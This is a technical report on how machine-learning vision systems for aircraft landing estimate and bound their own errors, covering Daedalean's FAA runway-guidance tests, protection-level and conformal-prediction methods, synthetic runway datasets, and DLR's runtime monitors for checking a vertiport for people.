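The first part of the loss penalises high stated uncertainty, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with that uncertainty. For a given error e, the loss is lowest when the stated uncertainty s equals the size of e. A network that fits its training pictures closely makes small errors on them, so it learns to give small values of s. As with a classifier, this can make it overconfident on new pictures.

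Daedalean used an ensemble of four networks to allow for this. Each network outputs an estimate and a variance. The combined variance is the average of the four output variances, which represents aleatory uncertainty, plus the variance of the four estimates, which represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose each network outputs a standard deviation of 0.3° for an angle. If their estimates are 9.9°, 10.0°, 10.2° and 10.3°, the combined standard deviation is 0.34°. If the estimates are 8°, 10°, 11° and 13°, it rises to 1.8°.

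The company had over 200,000 labelled real images from 14 airports, plus 30,000 synthetic ones. It held back several sets from training. The table gives the share of errors within one stated standard deviation for four of the six outputs, in an example that Balduzzi and colleagues took after 275 rounds of training (a full run could last 1,000):

| Images held back | Vanishing point, vertical | Left-right angle | Bisector angle | Distance to threshold |
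|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames from the training flights | 73% | 78% | 84% | 76% |
| Whole approaches at Buochs, a runway used in training | 81% | 77% | 82% | 80% |
| Whole approaches at Brno, a runway used in training | 23% | 42% | 96% | 28% |
| Runways never used in training | 23% | 22% | 78% | 27% |

On familiar material the network was somewhat underconfident. On new runways it was badly overconfident in three of these four outputs. If errors are normally distributed around zero and only 23% fall within one stated standard deviation, the true standard deviation is about 3.4 times the stated one. Some of the shortfall from the expected 68% was due to bias, since the errors on new runways tended to be in one direction. The Brno figures are just as poor for two of the outputs, although the network had trained on other approaches to that runway.

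The errors were also larger on new runways. The median error in the vertical position of the vanishing point rose from 1.6 pixels on the random frames to 16.8 on new runways, where one error in 20 exceeded 292 pixels. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some features of its training runways, and that it needed more data, a simpler design or stronger artificial variation of the training images.

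They also tested the trained ensemble's uncertainties more generally. If the uncertainties are accurate, dividing each error by its stated standard deviation should produce a standard normal distribution, whichever picture the error came from. Combining all six errors into one squared distance, weighted by the stated uncertainties, should produce a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom, which has an average of 6 and exceeds 12.6 only 5% of the time. The first check came out roughly right, although most uncertainties were too large and the largest departures from the normal curve were at the extremes. Those departures are a concern because rare, large errors matter most for a landing.

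The ensemble's estimates of epistemic uncertainty were too high. This puzzled Balduzzi and colleagues, because four networks with the same design and training data should, if anything, agree too much. The researchers suggest that the networks may have been unstable.

### From frame errors to a failure probability

To draw conclusions about a landing, the project had to work out how errors on individual images affected the whole system's behaviour over thousands of frames. It began by bounding the generalisation gap, the difference between the average error on a test set and the average error in service.

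The bound uses normalised errors, which are errors divided by their stated standard deviation. If n of them are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Balduzzi and colleagues took n as one million and cautiously assumed that σ was below 5, which puts the average's standard deviation below 0.005. They wanted the bounds to have an overall failure probability of about one in ten million, which requires a margin of 5.76 standard deviations, or 0.029. The average normalised error for the horizontal position of the vanishing point was 0.284, so the average in service should lie between 0.255 and 0.313.

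This bound is tight, but it assumes a test set of a million images, and the project collected no test set. The system was still in development, and the work would have taken about 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, then six weeks of labelling by 20 people. Balduzzi and colleagues instead took averages from the validation images, which developers use to choose between designs, and assumed that a million test images would have given the same values. They also left out one runway because its errors were too biased, so the bound does not cover the kind of case where it is most needed.

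Frames from the same approach are also not independent. On the training approaches, the extractor's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames. A million frames would then carry about as much information as 55,000 independent ones, and the margin would grow from 0.029 to about 0.12.

Correlation also limits how much filtering can help. Averaging 12 independent errors, or two seconds of video, reduces their spread by a factor of 3.5. If the errors persist for three seconds, averaging over two barely helps, and no amount of averaging removes a bias. Balduzzi and colleagues tested the Kalman filter by simulating two approaches 20 times each and adding random errors to every frame. The filter removed the large outliers, but the simulation drew each frame's error independently, from the distribution that excluded the biased runway. The filter is also designed for errors that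 average zero, although the calculated range for four of the six outputs excludes zero.

For the detector, they calculated how often the system would lose a runway it was already tracking. The tracker drops a runway after a set number of consecutive misses, n. If the network misses the runway in a proportion p of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance of at least one such run in N frames is approximately

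N × (1 − p) × pⁿ.

Five minutes of video contains 1,800 frames. With an assumed miss rate of 10% and a limit of five misses, the result is 1,800 × 0.9 × 0.1⁵, or about 0.016. Raising the limit to ten gives about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, so five extra frames, less than a second of video, appear to make the system 100,000 times as reliable.

Nearly all of that gain comes from the independence assumption. If the network still misses 10% of frames overall, but each miss has a 50% chance of being followed by another, new runs of misses begin in 5% of frames, or about 90 times in five minutes. Each run has a one-in-512 chance of reaching ten frames, so the chance of losing the runway is about 16%, a million times the original figure.

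Balduzzi and colleagues say that a full assessment would include the correlation between errors in successive frames, and they give reasons both for and against expecting it. Haze or an awkward angle affects many frames in a row, but some network errors disappear when the picture changes slightly. They did not measure how long the detector's misses last. The three-second figure is for the extractor, but if the detector's misses last about as long, ten frames, or 1.7 seconds, could easily fall within a single run of misses.

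Losing the runway should also be one of the safer failures. During a run of misses, the software extrapolates the runway's position, which Balduzzi and colleagues list as a possible cause of wrong guidance. Raising the limit from five misses to ten therefore makes lost runways rarer but allows more time for wrong guidance, which is more dangerous.

Their formula for false runways has a similar gap, because it assumes that false detections are random. The tracker accepts a runway only after several consecutive detections line up. If 10% of frames contain a random false detection, and each must fall within the same hundredth of the picture, the chance of five in a row is (0.1 × 0.01)⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. But a road that resembles a runway stays in the same place from frame to frame and can easily pass the test. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this and say the false runways in their flight tests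 were of this kind.

Balduzzi and colleagues drew a fault tree for wrong guidance given without a warning, with branches such as a wrong runway width and a lock on something that is not a runway. They put no numbers on the tree, and the project did not produce a probability for the event.

### Catching unfamiliar images

These calculations apply only to images from within the ODD, so the design includes out-of-distribution detection. Some of the checks are conventional code that compares a rough position from satellite navigation with the permitted approach area and rejects images whose brightness, contrast or sharpness is outside set limits.

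Another check uses the ensemble's combined uncertainty. The software scales it by the average uncertainty on the training images and rejects the crop if the result exceeds a threshold. The check is mainly meant to catch crops that contain no runway, which the extractor would otherwise still convert into a position. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on false detections collected in flight, and the scaled uncertainty clearly separated them from real runways.

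At the chosen threshold, precision was 98.6% and recall 96.4%. This seems to mean that the check accepted 96.4% of real runways, and that 98.6% of the crops it accepted showed a runway. The accompanying definitions suggest the reverse, but recall rises with the threshold, which fits only this reading. The real runways that the check rejected were very far away, very close or hard to see. A looser threshold would have accepted 99.1% of real runways, but only 87.6% of the accepted crops would have shown a runway.

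The check cannot catch a confident error that all four networks share. It also should not reject a runway merely for being unfamiliar, because the ODD includes any marked hard-surface runway. Better training therefore has to fix the overconfidence on new runways.

### The Florida flights

On 31 March 2021, Daedalean demonstrated a prototype on a Cessna 182 in Florida, with FAA researchers present. The aircraft made two flights, with 18 approaches according to the summary and 20 plotted in the appendix. The approaches were to runways at Melbourne, Sebastian and Vero Beach. The system had been trained on images from the first two airports but not from Vero Beach.

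The prototype did not have out-of-distribution detection, a safeguard Daedalean had not finished. Its onboard computer was so slow that the runway detector ran only once every 1.4 seconds. The comparison data came from ordinary GPS, with an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres, so the tests could not confirm accuracy finer than that.

On the first approach, to Sebastian, the system began giving guidance at about 1.9 nautical miles and stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track most of the way. On two later approaches, the pilot deliberately turned sharply and the system lost the runway for a few seconds, but the monitor meant to report the loss did not exist yet.

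Vero Beach has parallel runways. On two of the four approaches to the left runway, the detector picked up several runways, including a parallel one that came into view first, and the system could not determine which one was the target. Its uncertainty rose very high, and it correctly gave no guidance. It also gave no guidance on the last landing of the day, when the light was too poor for its operational design domain, although FAA pilots noted that they could see the runway.

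Between airports, however, the system briefly tracked a river as a runway. Two bridges across it resembled the ends of a runway. The uncertainty check might have caught this if it had been running, since it did well on similar false detections afterwards.

A less obvious error occurred on the first approach of the second flight, to the right-hand runway at Vero Beach. The database listed the runway as slightly narrower than it was, so the system underestimated both distance and height, and nothing flagged the error. Distances scale with the listed width, so a width 10% too small makes the system estimate a height of 300 feet as 270. The angles hardly change, and the outline drawn over the runway on the display still fits. A separate height measurement could detect such an error, but image checks cannot, and neither can an ensemble, because all four networks can interpret the image correctly.

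Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. The flights support the claim that the method works on some runways that were new to it, but they provide very little evidence about rare errors. Even 18 perfect approaches would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 15% per approach.

### The product and the company since then

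Daedalean meant to sell the technology as an aid for pilots. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reported that it was working with the avionics maker Avidyne on systems to retrofit to light aircraft and helicopters. EASA also used the landing aid as an example in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. It takes up 14 pages of Annex 2, where EASA applies its draft guidelines to use cases, partly to see whether applicants can meet them. Issue 02 covers assistance to humans and human-AI teams, and leaves advanced automation to a later issue.

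In August 2025, Destinus (2025) announced that it would buy Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs (about $225 million). Destinus first planned to build hypersonic aircraft and now makes uncrewed aircraft for military and civil customers, including a cruise missile used in Ukraine (Warwick, *Uncrewed Startup Destinus To Buy AI Avionics Developer Daedalean*). *Destinus completes $225m acquisition of AI avionics firm Daedalean* (Aerospace Testing International, 2026) reported the completed sale on 5 January 2026. In *Destinus Buying Daedalean For CHF 180 Million To Advance Aviation-Grade AI*, Chowdhry (2026) expected work on civil pilot assistance to continue under Destinus.

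It is unclear whether any regulator ever approved the landing aid. When Destinus announced the purchase, it described Daedalean's software as "certifiable", which describes its design and does not mean it has a certificate. The FAA is still studying how to certify this kind of system. Its *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), published in July, concerns the most demanding assurance level, which Balduzzi and colleagues assigned to guidance for an aircraft that lands itself.

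## Experiments that bound the error of camera-based landing

Daedalean's project with the FAA ended without estimating the probability that the system would give wrong guidance without warning, and its network was badly overconfident on runways it had not trained on. Researchers at Stanford University and Airbus have since tried to compute an error bound for camera-based landing like the one satellite receivers compute. They treat the corners of the runway like satellites. A database gives the true position of each corner, and a neural network measures where it appears in the image. Four corners provide slightly more information than the software needs to calculate the aircraft's position, so it can use the surplus to check whether the measurements are consistent.

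### Checking the corners against one another

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) built the network and the check described in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. (Valentin had also co-written the Daedalean report.) The network takes a 224 × 224 pixel crop around the runway and produces a coarse grid of scores for each corner. A softmax turns each grid into weights that add up to one, and the estimated corner is the weighted average of the cell positions. The estimate can therefore fall between cells, which allows a much finer position than the grid. For example, if two neighbouring cells have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, it lies a quarter of the way from the first to the second. A separate output layer gives a standard deviation for each coordinate, so the network outputs a normal distribution for each one instead of a single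 point.

The training loss is the same type as Daedalean's, log s + e²/(2s²), where e is the error and s is the standard deviation the network predicts. Suppose the errors on one kind of image have a true standard deviation of 2 pixels. The average loss is 1.19 if the network predicts 2 pixels, 2.00 if it predicts 1 pixel, and 1.51 if it predicts 4 pixels. The correct prediction gives the lowest loss, and overconfidence by a factor of two raises the loss more than underconfidence by the same factor.

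To measure calibration, Valentin and colleagues picked a probability, such as 90%, and computed the value that each true coordinate should fall below with that probability. They counted how often it did, and repeated this across the whole range of probabilities. Since a calibrated network can still output distributions too wide to be useful, they also measured sharpness, defined here as the size of the predicted standard deviations.

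The images came from Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD), a public dataset, with 10,093 used for training and 1,261 for validation. Three versions of the network had average errors of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 pixels. The same networks with a conventional output layer had errors of 1.46 to 10.59 pixels. The typical predicted standard deviation was about 1 pixel, and the predictions were well calibrated but slightly overconfident. Valentin and colleagues estimate that every standard deviation would need to be about 20% larger to match the errors on the validation images.

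The researchers set those images aside at random, so many of them probably show runways that also appear in the training images. Daedalean's network had also done well on random frames like these. The crops were easy too, because the researchers cut them out using the runway's known position, so the network was never tested on a detector's faulty crops.

The consistency check adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, the satellite receiver's own test for faults. Four corners give eight coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and orientation. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the measured corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones. It then calculates where the corners should appear from that position and orientation, and takes the differences from the measured corners as residuals. It divides each residual by its stated standard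 deviation, squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for the fitting.

If the network's errors follow the stated distributions, this sum has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each spare coordinate, so it exceeds a value t with probability e^(−t/2). A designer who accepts one false alarm in 100,000 images would set the threshold at 23.

Valentin and colleagues tested the check on a mistake by their network, which had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible position of the aircraft fits both the correct near corners and the wrong far ones, so the residuals are large. They added the same 184-metre error to the predictions for all the validation images, and the resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones. The test covered only one type and size of fault, and a smaller error would be harder to tell from noise.

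If the stated uncertainties are too small, the check flags ordinary errors as faults. When errors are 20% larger than stated, the false-alarm rate in the example rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 3,000. If they were 3.4 times as large as stated, as they were for some of Daedalean's outputs on new runways, the check would reject about 37% of images. An overconfident network would be unusable before it was dangerous, because nearly every approach would end in a go-around.

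That is true only if the errors in the four corners are independent. If all four shift by the same few pixels, the result is almost identical to what a slightly turned camera would produce, so the residuals stay near zero. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets worse as the errors become more correlated, and fails completely when the correlation is perfect. They also recommend slight underconfidence to keep the check sensitive, but by their own account of the mathematics this makes it less sensitive, because larger stated uncertainties let more faults through.

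### A bound that allows for missed faults

A set of corners can pass the check and still give a wrong position. In August 2026, an overlapping team added the missing piece, a protection level. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, derive it as follows, with example values for the probabilities:

1. They allow a probability of 10⁻⁵ that the error exceeds the bound without an alert. Half of this covers ordinary noise and half covers faults.
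2. They define a fault as an error that doesn't fit the noise model, such as a misidentified corner, and give each corner a one-in-10,000 chance of one. With four corners, that makes about four faults in 10,000 images.
3. They set the alarm threshold so that noise alone triggers it in one image in 100,000.
4. Dividing the fault allowance, 5 × 10⁻⁶, by the chance of a fault, 4 × 10⁻⁴, gives 0.0125. The check may therefore miss 1.25% of faults. A fault that escapes this often leaves a residual of about 7 standard deviations.
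5. For each corner, they find the direction of error that moves the calculated position furthest while leaving the smallest residual. The ratio of the two is the slope, g.
6. They multiply the largest slope by 7 and add a margin for noise. With an allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the margin is about 4.6 standard deviations of the position error, σ.

The protection level is then 7g + 4.6σ. If the worst fault moves the position by 2 metres per unit of residual, and σ is 3 metres, the bound is about 28 metres. For every image, the software computes a new bound for each direction of movement and each angle of the aircraft.

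Bruvik and colleagues calculated bounds for a simulated runway 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide, seen by a 12-megapixel camera with noise of 1 pixel in each coordinate. The weakest direction was along the runway:

| Distance to the runway | Points measured | Source of the aircraft's attitude | Bound along the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 | The image | Over 700 m |
| 2 km | 4 | Other instruments | Under 140 m |
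| 1 km | 4 | The image | Over 400 m |
| 1 km | 20 | The image | About 32 m |
| 1 km | 30 | The image | Under 26 m |

A runway seen head-on changes appearance in almost the same way whether the aircraft moves forward or tilts its nose. Estimating both from the image can confuse them, so taking the attitude (pitch, roll and heading) from other instruments helps a lot. The bounds on sideways and vertical error were 24 to 52 metres when attitude was estimated from the image, and about 2.5 and 6 metres at a distance of 2 kilometres when attitude was known.

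Bruvik and colleagues do not compare these figures with the limits for any real operation. At 1 kilometre, a camera using only the four corners and no outside help would have an error bound of 400 metres along the runway, ten times the 40-metre horizontal limit of the LPV-200 satellite approach. An error along the runway is less dangerous than a sideways error of the same size, but on a 3° descent, 400 metres still puts the aircraft 21 metres above or below the correct path. With 20 points, the bound would be within the LPV-200 limit if the assumptions hold.

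LPV-200 also allows a missed alert in only 2 × 10⁻⁷ of approaches, which is 50 times stricter than the example, and an approach contains many images. Repeating the calculation with that allowance widens the four-corner bound by just under a fifth. The increase is small because the calculation assumes a normal distribution, whose tails thin out very quickly. If large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts, the bound has to widen by more.

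The assumed fault rate is a bigger problem, because Bruvik and colleagues had no fault records for neural networks to base it on. With four corners and unknown attitude, the check can handle only one bad corner at a time, because it needs the other three to determine the position. Nothing detects two or more simultaneous faults, so the chance of their occurring has to fit within the allowance. If each corner fails independently with probability p, that chance is about 6p², which reaches the LPV-200 allowance when p is one in 5,500. At higher fault rates, no finite error bound exists.

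It is also doubtful that the corner errors are independent. When Valentin's network misplaced the far end of the runway, it got two corners wrong at once. The check happened to catch that error, but the four-corner protection level does not cover two simultaneous faults. Measuring more points along the runway would help. Knowing the aircraft's attitude would also help, because two good corners would then be enough to calculate its position.

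Nobody has yet measured how often this bound holds for a real network. The simulation used noise that followed the assumed distribution, so it could not have revealed a failure of that assumption. The protection level is proportional to the stated pixel uncertainty, so if the network's figures are too small by a factor of 3.4, the bound is too small by the same factor. Bruvik and colleagues say that anyone using it in operation must first put a limit on the network's fault rate and validate its calibration. They leave tests on real runway images to later work.

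### Learning the margin from examples

Conformal prediction does not require a fault rate or a normal distribution. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an earlier step, in which a detector draws a box around the runway. The box has to contain the whole runway because the next network locates the runway's corners inside it.

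Ordinary detectors are bad at predicting a box that contains the whole runway. The two that Zouzou and colleagues trained scored 97% and 98% on the usual measure, which rewards a large overlap between the predicted and true boxes. They scored about 1% on a version that also required the predicted box to contain the whole runway, because their boxes, though close, almost always cut off an edge.

The remedy is to enlarge every box by a margin learned from labelled calibration images. For each image, the researchers measured how far the true runway extended beyond each side of the predicted box. They wanted the enlarged box to contain the runway at least 70% of the time, which allowed 30% failures, or 7.5% for each of the four sides. They therefore set each side's margin to the distance that was sufficient in about 92.5% of the calibration images. Splitting the allowance this way is cautious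 because sides sometimes fail on the same image.

In the test, between 73.9% and 77.1% of the enlarged boxes contained the runway, depending on the detector and on whether the margin was a fixed number of pixels or proportional to the box's size. The margin averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side. Scores on the stricter measure rose from about 1% to between 53% and 57%.

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) gives the general form of the guarantee. With n calibration images and an allowed failure rate of α, a set based on a single score contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − α and, if no scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). This probability is an average over the random choice of both the calibration images and the new image. The guarantee requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that the new image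 could just as well have been one of the calibration images.

The 70% guarantee applies to the average over all images, so coverage can be lower at a particular airport or in a particular kind of weather. If a tenth of the images are hazy and the box fails on all of them, 78% coverage on the rest still meets the target. The runway experiment also includes only boxes that the researchers had paired with a real runway, so it doesn't bound how often the detector misses a runway or mistakes a road for one.

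70% is far from what a landing needs. With n calibration images, the method cannot support a failure rate below 1/(n + 1), because none of those images is extreme enough. To meet LPV-200's allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁷, split over four sides, a developer would need about 20 million independent images.

In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) took a different approach at Airbus. Their method offers no formal guarantee but can draw on far more data. They froze a finished network that finds runway corners and trained extra output layers to estimate the uncertainty of each corner. They then rescaled these estimates with a form of temperature scaling, using held-out images. The predicted corner positions do not change, which matters in aviation because a developer who alters a network's predictions may have to validate or certify it again.

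The extra layers output a covariance for each corner, which describes the typical size of the errors in each direction and how the horizontal and vertical errors vary together. When Klushyn and colleagues checked the covariances on landing images, the share of errors inside each stated region was close to the stated probability. This match is also an average over images like those in the dataset, and they did not prove that it will hold for new ones.

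The result is weaker than it looks. The evaluation counts only detections that already match a real object reasonably well, which leaves out the worst mistakes. It also typically compares probabilities between 1% and 99%, whereas landing limits concern errors thousands of times rarer.

Tests by Klushyn and colleagues on a benchmark of photographs of people show why the rare errors need separate attention. For the large version of one network, the average gap between stated and observed coverage was 0.060 when errors were modeled with a normal distribution. The gap fell to 0.002 with a Student-t distribution, which allows for more large errors. Klushyn and colleagues trace the large errors partly to the network's original training loss, which does little to remove gross mistakes because it gives them very little weight. Errors in locating runway corners fitted the normal distribution much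 better, probably because runways have similar shapes and are rarely blocked from view. The landing system uses the normal distribution in any case, because the software that receives its output expects one.

The uncertainty estimates were also less well calibrated for the aircraft's position than for the runway corners in the image. Far from the runway, a small error in locating a corner can cause a large error in position, and the straight-line approximation used to convert corner uncertainty into position uncertainty becomes inaccurate. The conversion also treats the camera's lens and mounting as perfectly known. Better calibration of the corners cannot fix either problem.

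### When the camera joins other sensors

The Airbus system passes its position estimate and covariance to a Kalman filter, which combines them with data from satellite navigation, radio beacons, inertial sensors and the radio altimeter. The filter cannot check the camera image independently. It weights each source by the inverse of its reported variance (the square of the standard deviation), so an overconfident camera estimate gets too much weight.

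Suppose an aircraft is 100 metres up. The other sensors together give 100 metres, with a standard deviation of 3 metres. In haze, the camera reads 109 metres, with a standard deviation of 9 metres. If the camera's reported uncertainty is correct, the weights are 1/9 for the other sensors and 1/81 for the camera. The camera gets a tenth of the total weight, and the combined height is 100.9 metres.

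If the camera's stated error is 1 metre instead of 9, its weight is 1 against 1/9, or 90% of the total. The combined height is 108.1 metres, so the aircraft is 8 metres lower than the system's estimate. The filter calculates a standard deviation of 0.95 metres for this height, which makes an 8-metre error look practically impossible. Over many hazy images, the typical error would be about 8 metres, compared with 3 without the camera.

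Filters often discard readings that are too far from their predictions, but a filter might still accept this one. The camera and the other sensors differ by 9 metres. Given the stated uncertainties, the standard deviation of that difference is 3.2 metres, so the reading is 2.8 standard deviations off, which is within a common cut-off of three.

Haze also lasts longer than one frame. After six frames with the same error, a second of video at Daedalean's rate, the combined height is 108.8 metres with a calculated standard deviation of 0.4. A correct reading from the other sensors would then move the estimate by only about 16 centimetres. (A real filter lets its uncertainty grow between readings, which weakens this effect.)

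Even if the camera's stated error of 9 metres is correct, six such frames would cause an error of 3.6 metres, because the filter treats them as independent evidence. Klushyn and colleagues do not smooth the camera's output over time, so that the errors stay as independent as possible, but they cannot remove a cause that affects every frame.

### Synthetic runways and clear weather

Only the Airbus experiment uses images exclusively from real flights. Klushyn and colleagues had more than a million images, which onboard cameras took from about 6 kilometres out until touchdown, by day, at night and in twilight. Differential GPS provided the true positions. The researchers report dividing the images by percentage but do not mention separating them by airport, so the test images may show runways that the network had trained on.

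Zouzou and colleagues trained their detectors on synthetic images and tested them on a mix of synthetic images and real landing footage. Valentin and colleagues appear to have used synthetic images, and they say their method still needs testing on real ones. Bruvik and colleagues used only simulated geometry. None of these systems steered an aircraft in the experiments.

The choice of synthetic images can change the results considerably. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) adds about 110,000 new images of runways at 260 of the world's busiest airports. The first version of LARD covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. *LARD 2.0* renders the same approaches with five programs: Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and two flight simulators. It puts about half the airports in the training set and half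 in the test set, so that no runway appears in both.

Bougacha and colleagues then trained detectors on different combinations of these sources. A detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, even though they showed the same airports in the same conditions. Training on all five sources gave the best overall results. A developer with images from only one program could therefore measure excellent accuracy and calibration but still know little about how the detector would perform on images from another program, let alone from a real camera.

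A network can also detect runways from outside its operational design domain. Bougacha and colleagues labelled some runways as just outside the permitted approach angles and distances. A detector trained without these runways as targets still found 57% of them, and one trained with them as targets found 95%. A detection therefore doesn't show that the aircraft is within the conditions for which anyone has checked the error bound.

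All the LARD 2.0 images show ideal weather, partly because some of the programs that generate them cannot produce anything else. The flight simulators can add cloud, darkness and rain, but LARD 2.0 leaves these conditions to later versions. A network trained and calibrated on this dataset therefore gets no examples of fog.

Klushyn and colleagues examined foggy approaches to Charlotte Douglas International Airport in North Carolina. Their network had been trained on real images in varied light, but fog still differed from its training data. The network failed in several frames, and the covariances it output to express its uncertainty did not consistently increase in those frames. Klushyn and colleagues conclude that the system needs a separate way to detect unfamiliar conditions, and warn that a navigation filter would otherwise give the bad readings too much weight.

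More calibration on familiar images would not solve this. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that no calibration-based method can guarantee coverage for data outside the range of the calibration set. One variant of conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data. When none is similar enough, it responds safely by returning an infinitely wide interval, which amounts to abstaining.

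It does not abstain when the inputs look familiar but the correct answers have changed. This can happen with runways too. Bougacha and colleagues found that the corner positions in a public airport database were usually wrong by a few metres, and sometimes by more after maintenance crews had repainted the markings. A repainted runway looks like any other, so the network can find its corners accurately and output a small uncertainty while the software calculates the aircraft's position from outdated coordinates.

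## Checking a landing site for people

A runway detector guides an aircraft, but a pilot or another system still decides whether to land. An air taxi is a small electric aircraft that lands vertically on a pad called a vertiport. Someone may have walked onto the pad, so a camera has to check it, and a classifier could itself decide from the images whether the aircraft lands.

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) describe a system of this kind that they built and flew at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). They focus mainly on its runtime monitors, which are separate functions that check the flight conditions and the camera's pictures and can reject the detector's answer.

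### The DLR flight tests

The detector is YOLOv7-tiny, a small object-detection network. Torens and colleagues trained it on a database of aerial photographs and on pictures from their own earlier flights. It processes up to 15 pictures a second and draws a box around each person it finds.

The aircraft was allowed to fly over one German airfield in daylight and good weather, at heights of up to 100 metres and speeds of up to 15 metres per second, with the camera tilted by up to 45°. The detector's operational design domain (ODD) was narrower, covering heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and tilts of up to 10°. The researchers chose these limits based on the available training data and engineering judgement.

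The lower height limit is a problem for landing because there are no grounds to trust the detector over the last 20 metres of the descent. At an assumed 1 metre per second, that leaves 20 seconds in which a person could walk onto the pad.

Two monitors supervise the detector, in line with EASA's guidance, which asks for checks on inputs outside the ODD:

- The ODD monitor reads the flight sensors. It compares height above ground, speed, camera tilt and position with the limits.
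- The out-of-distribution monitor measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and amount of edges. It flags values that were rare in the training pictures.

A "safety switch" marks the detector's answer as trustworthy only if both monitors accept the input. Neither monitor uses the detector's confidence. This is sensible because the detector often draws no box around a person it misses, so there is no confidence score to check.

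In October 2022 the team made 12 flights, using a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi and mannequins in place of people. On some flights they deliberately broke the limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45°. They took 6,993 pictures and labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 objects to find.

| Pictures | Precision (share of boxes that were right) | Recall (share of mannequins found) |
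|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The limits help. The first row includes pictures from inside the ODD, so recall outside it must have been below 0.51. But the detector still missed 13% of the mannequins when height, speed and tilt were all in range, over a plain concrete airfield in good weather.

Torens and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could hover for a few seconds and photograph the site several times. If misses were independent, taking five pictures would cut the chance of missing a person in all of them to about one in 27,000. But as with Daedalean's detector, errors may well persist from frame to frame, since someone in grey clothes on grey concrete looks much the same in every picture.

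On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. The aircraft stayed within its limits, so only the picture monitor could detect the fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure was at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the other flights. A simple threshold on the edge measure would have caught every blurred picture.

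That was an easy test. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a picture monitor on the same four properties for a runway detector. The detector made errors on 20.2% of ordinary synthetic images, by a strict standard that counted a box as an error if it overlapped the runway too loosely. The monitor rejected 19.1% of the images, and the detector had made errors on about 21% of those, so the monitor did hardly better than rejecting images at random.

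It reacted much more to damaged images, though not always usefully. With light random noise, it rejected almost every image, including the 68% that the detector had got right. With medium "frosted" blur, it failed to reject 85% of the errors, so the tape result does not extend to every kind of blur.

Dario and colleagues then added a check on the aircraft's position and attitude and a third monitor that looks for unusual values inside the network. Together, the three caught 48% of the errors on ordinary images and needlessly refused 31% of all images. The network still made errors on 18% of the images that got through, compared with 20% without any monitoring. The researchers conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

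### Four outcomes

Whether needless refusals matter depends on what the aircraft does next. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Aircraft lands | Aircraft diverts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the pad | Normal landing | Wasted time and energy, and perhaps a worse site |
| Someone on the pad | Possible death or serious injury | Injury avoided, at the same cost in time and energy |

Torens and colleagues say that failing to detect a person makes the situation unsafe immediately, while a false alarm becomes dangerous only when the aircraft can no longer go to another site, hover and look again, or hand over to a pilot. In their design, a pilot sees the camera picture and acts as the fallback, and the monitors do not yet control the autopilot.

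An electric aircraft can quickly run out of other places to land. The FAA first planned to require a reserve of 30 minutes' flying by day and 45 at night, as it does for aeroplanes. According to AIN (2024), an aviation news service, it then agreed to 20 minutes for aircraft that can land vertically anywhere along the route. The rule in the Federal Register requires the flight manual to set out that capability. The magazine Aerospace America reported that industry groups had argued that air taxis could come down almost immediately on any flat open surface. Their argument holds only if the surface is empty, and the camera has to establish that.

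Europe is stricter about where an air taxi may go. The magazine Vertical reported that alternates along the route must be designated vertiports, not random emergency sites. *Advance of EASA Position on Energy Reserve* (Arnsmeier, 2020) proposed a final reserve with enough energy for at least one go-around and another approach. If the alternate lies on the way to the destination, the operator must also set a point of no return. After that point, a false alarm at the destination is much more serious because the aircraft can no longer count on turning back.

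### How much doubt is acceptable, and when

The landing rule from the first section compared the probability of a blocked runway with a fixed cost of going around. Here the cost of leaving changes during the flight. Let p be the probability that someone is on the pad despite a "no person" answer, and q the same probability for the alternative site. Let a be the chance of a crash on the way there, and k the number of times worse a crash is than hitting one person. Landing is the better choice if

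p < q + k × a.

The figures below are invented for illustration, with k set at 5:

| Energy left | Alternative | q | a | Land if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | Staffed vertiport | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| 7 minutes | The same vertiport | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
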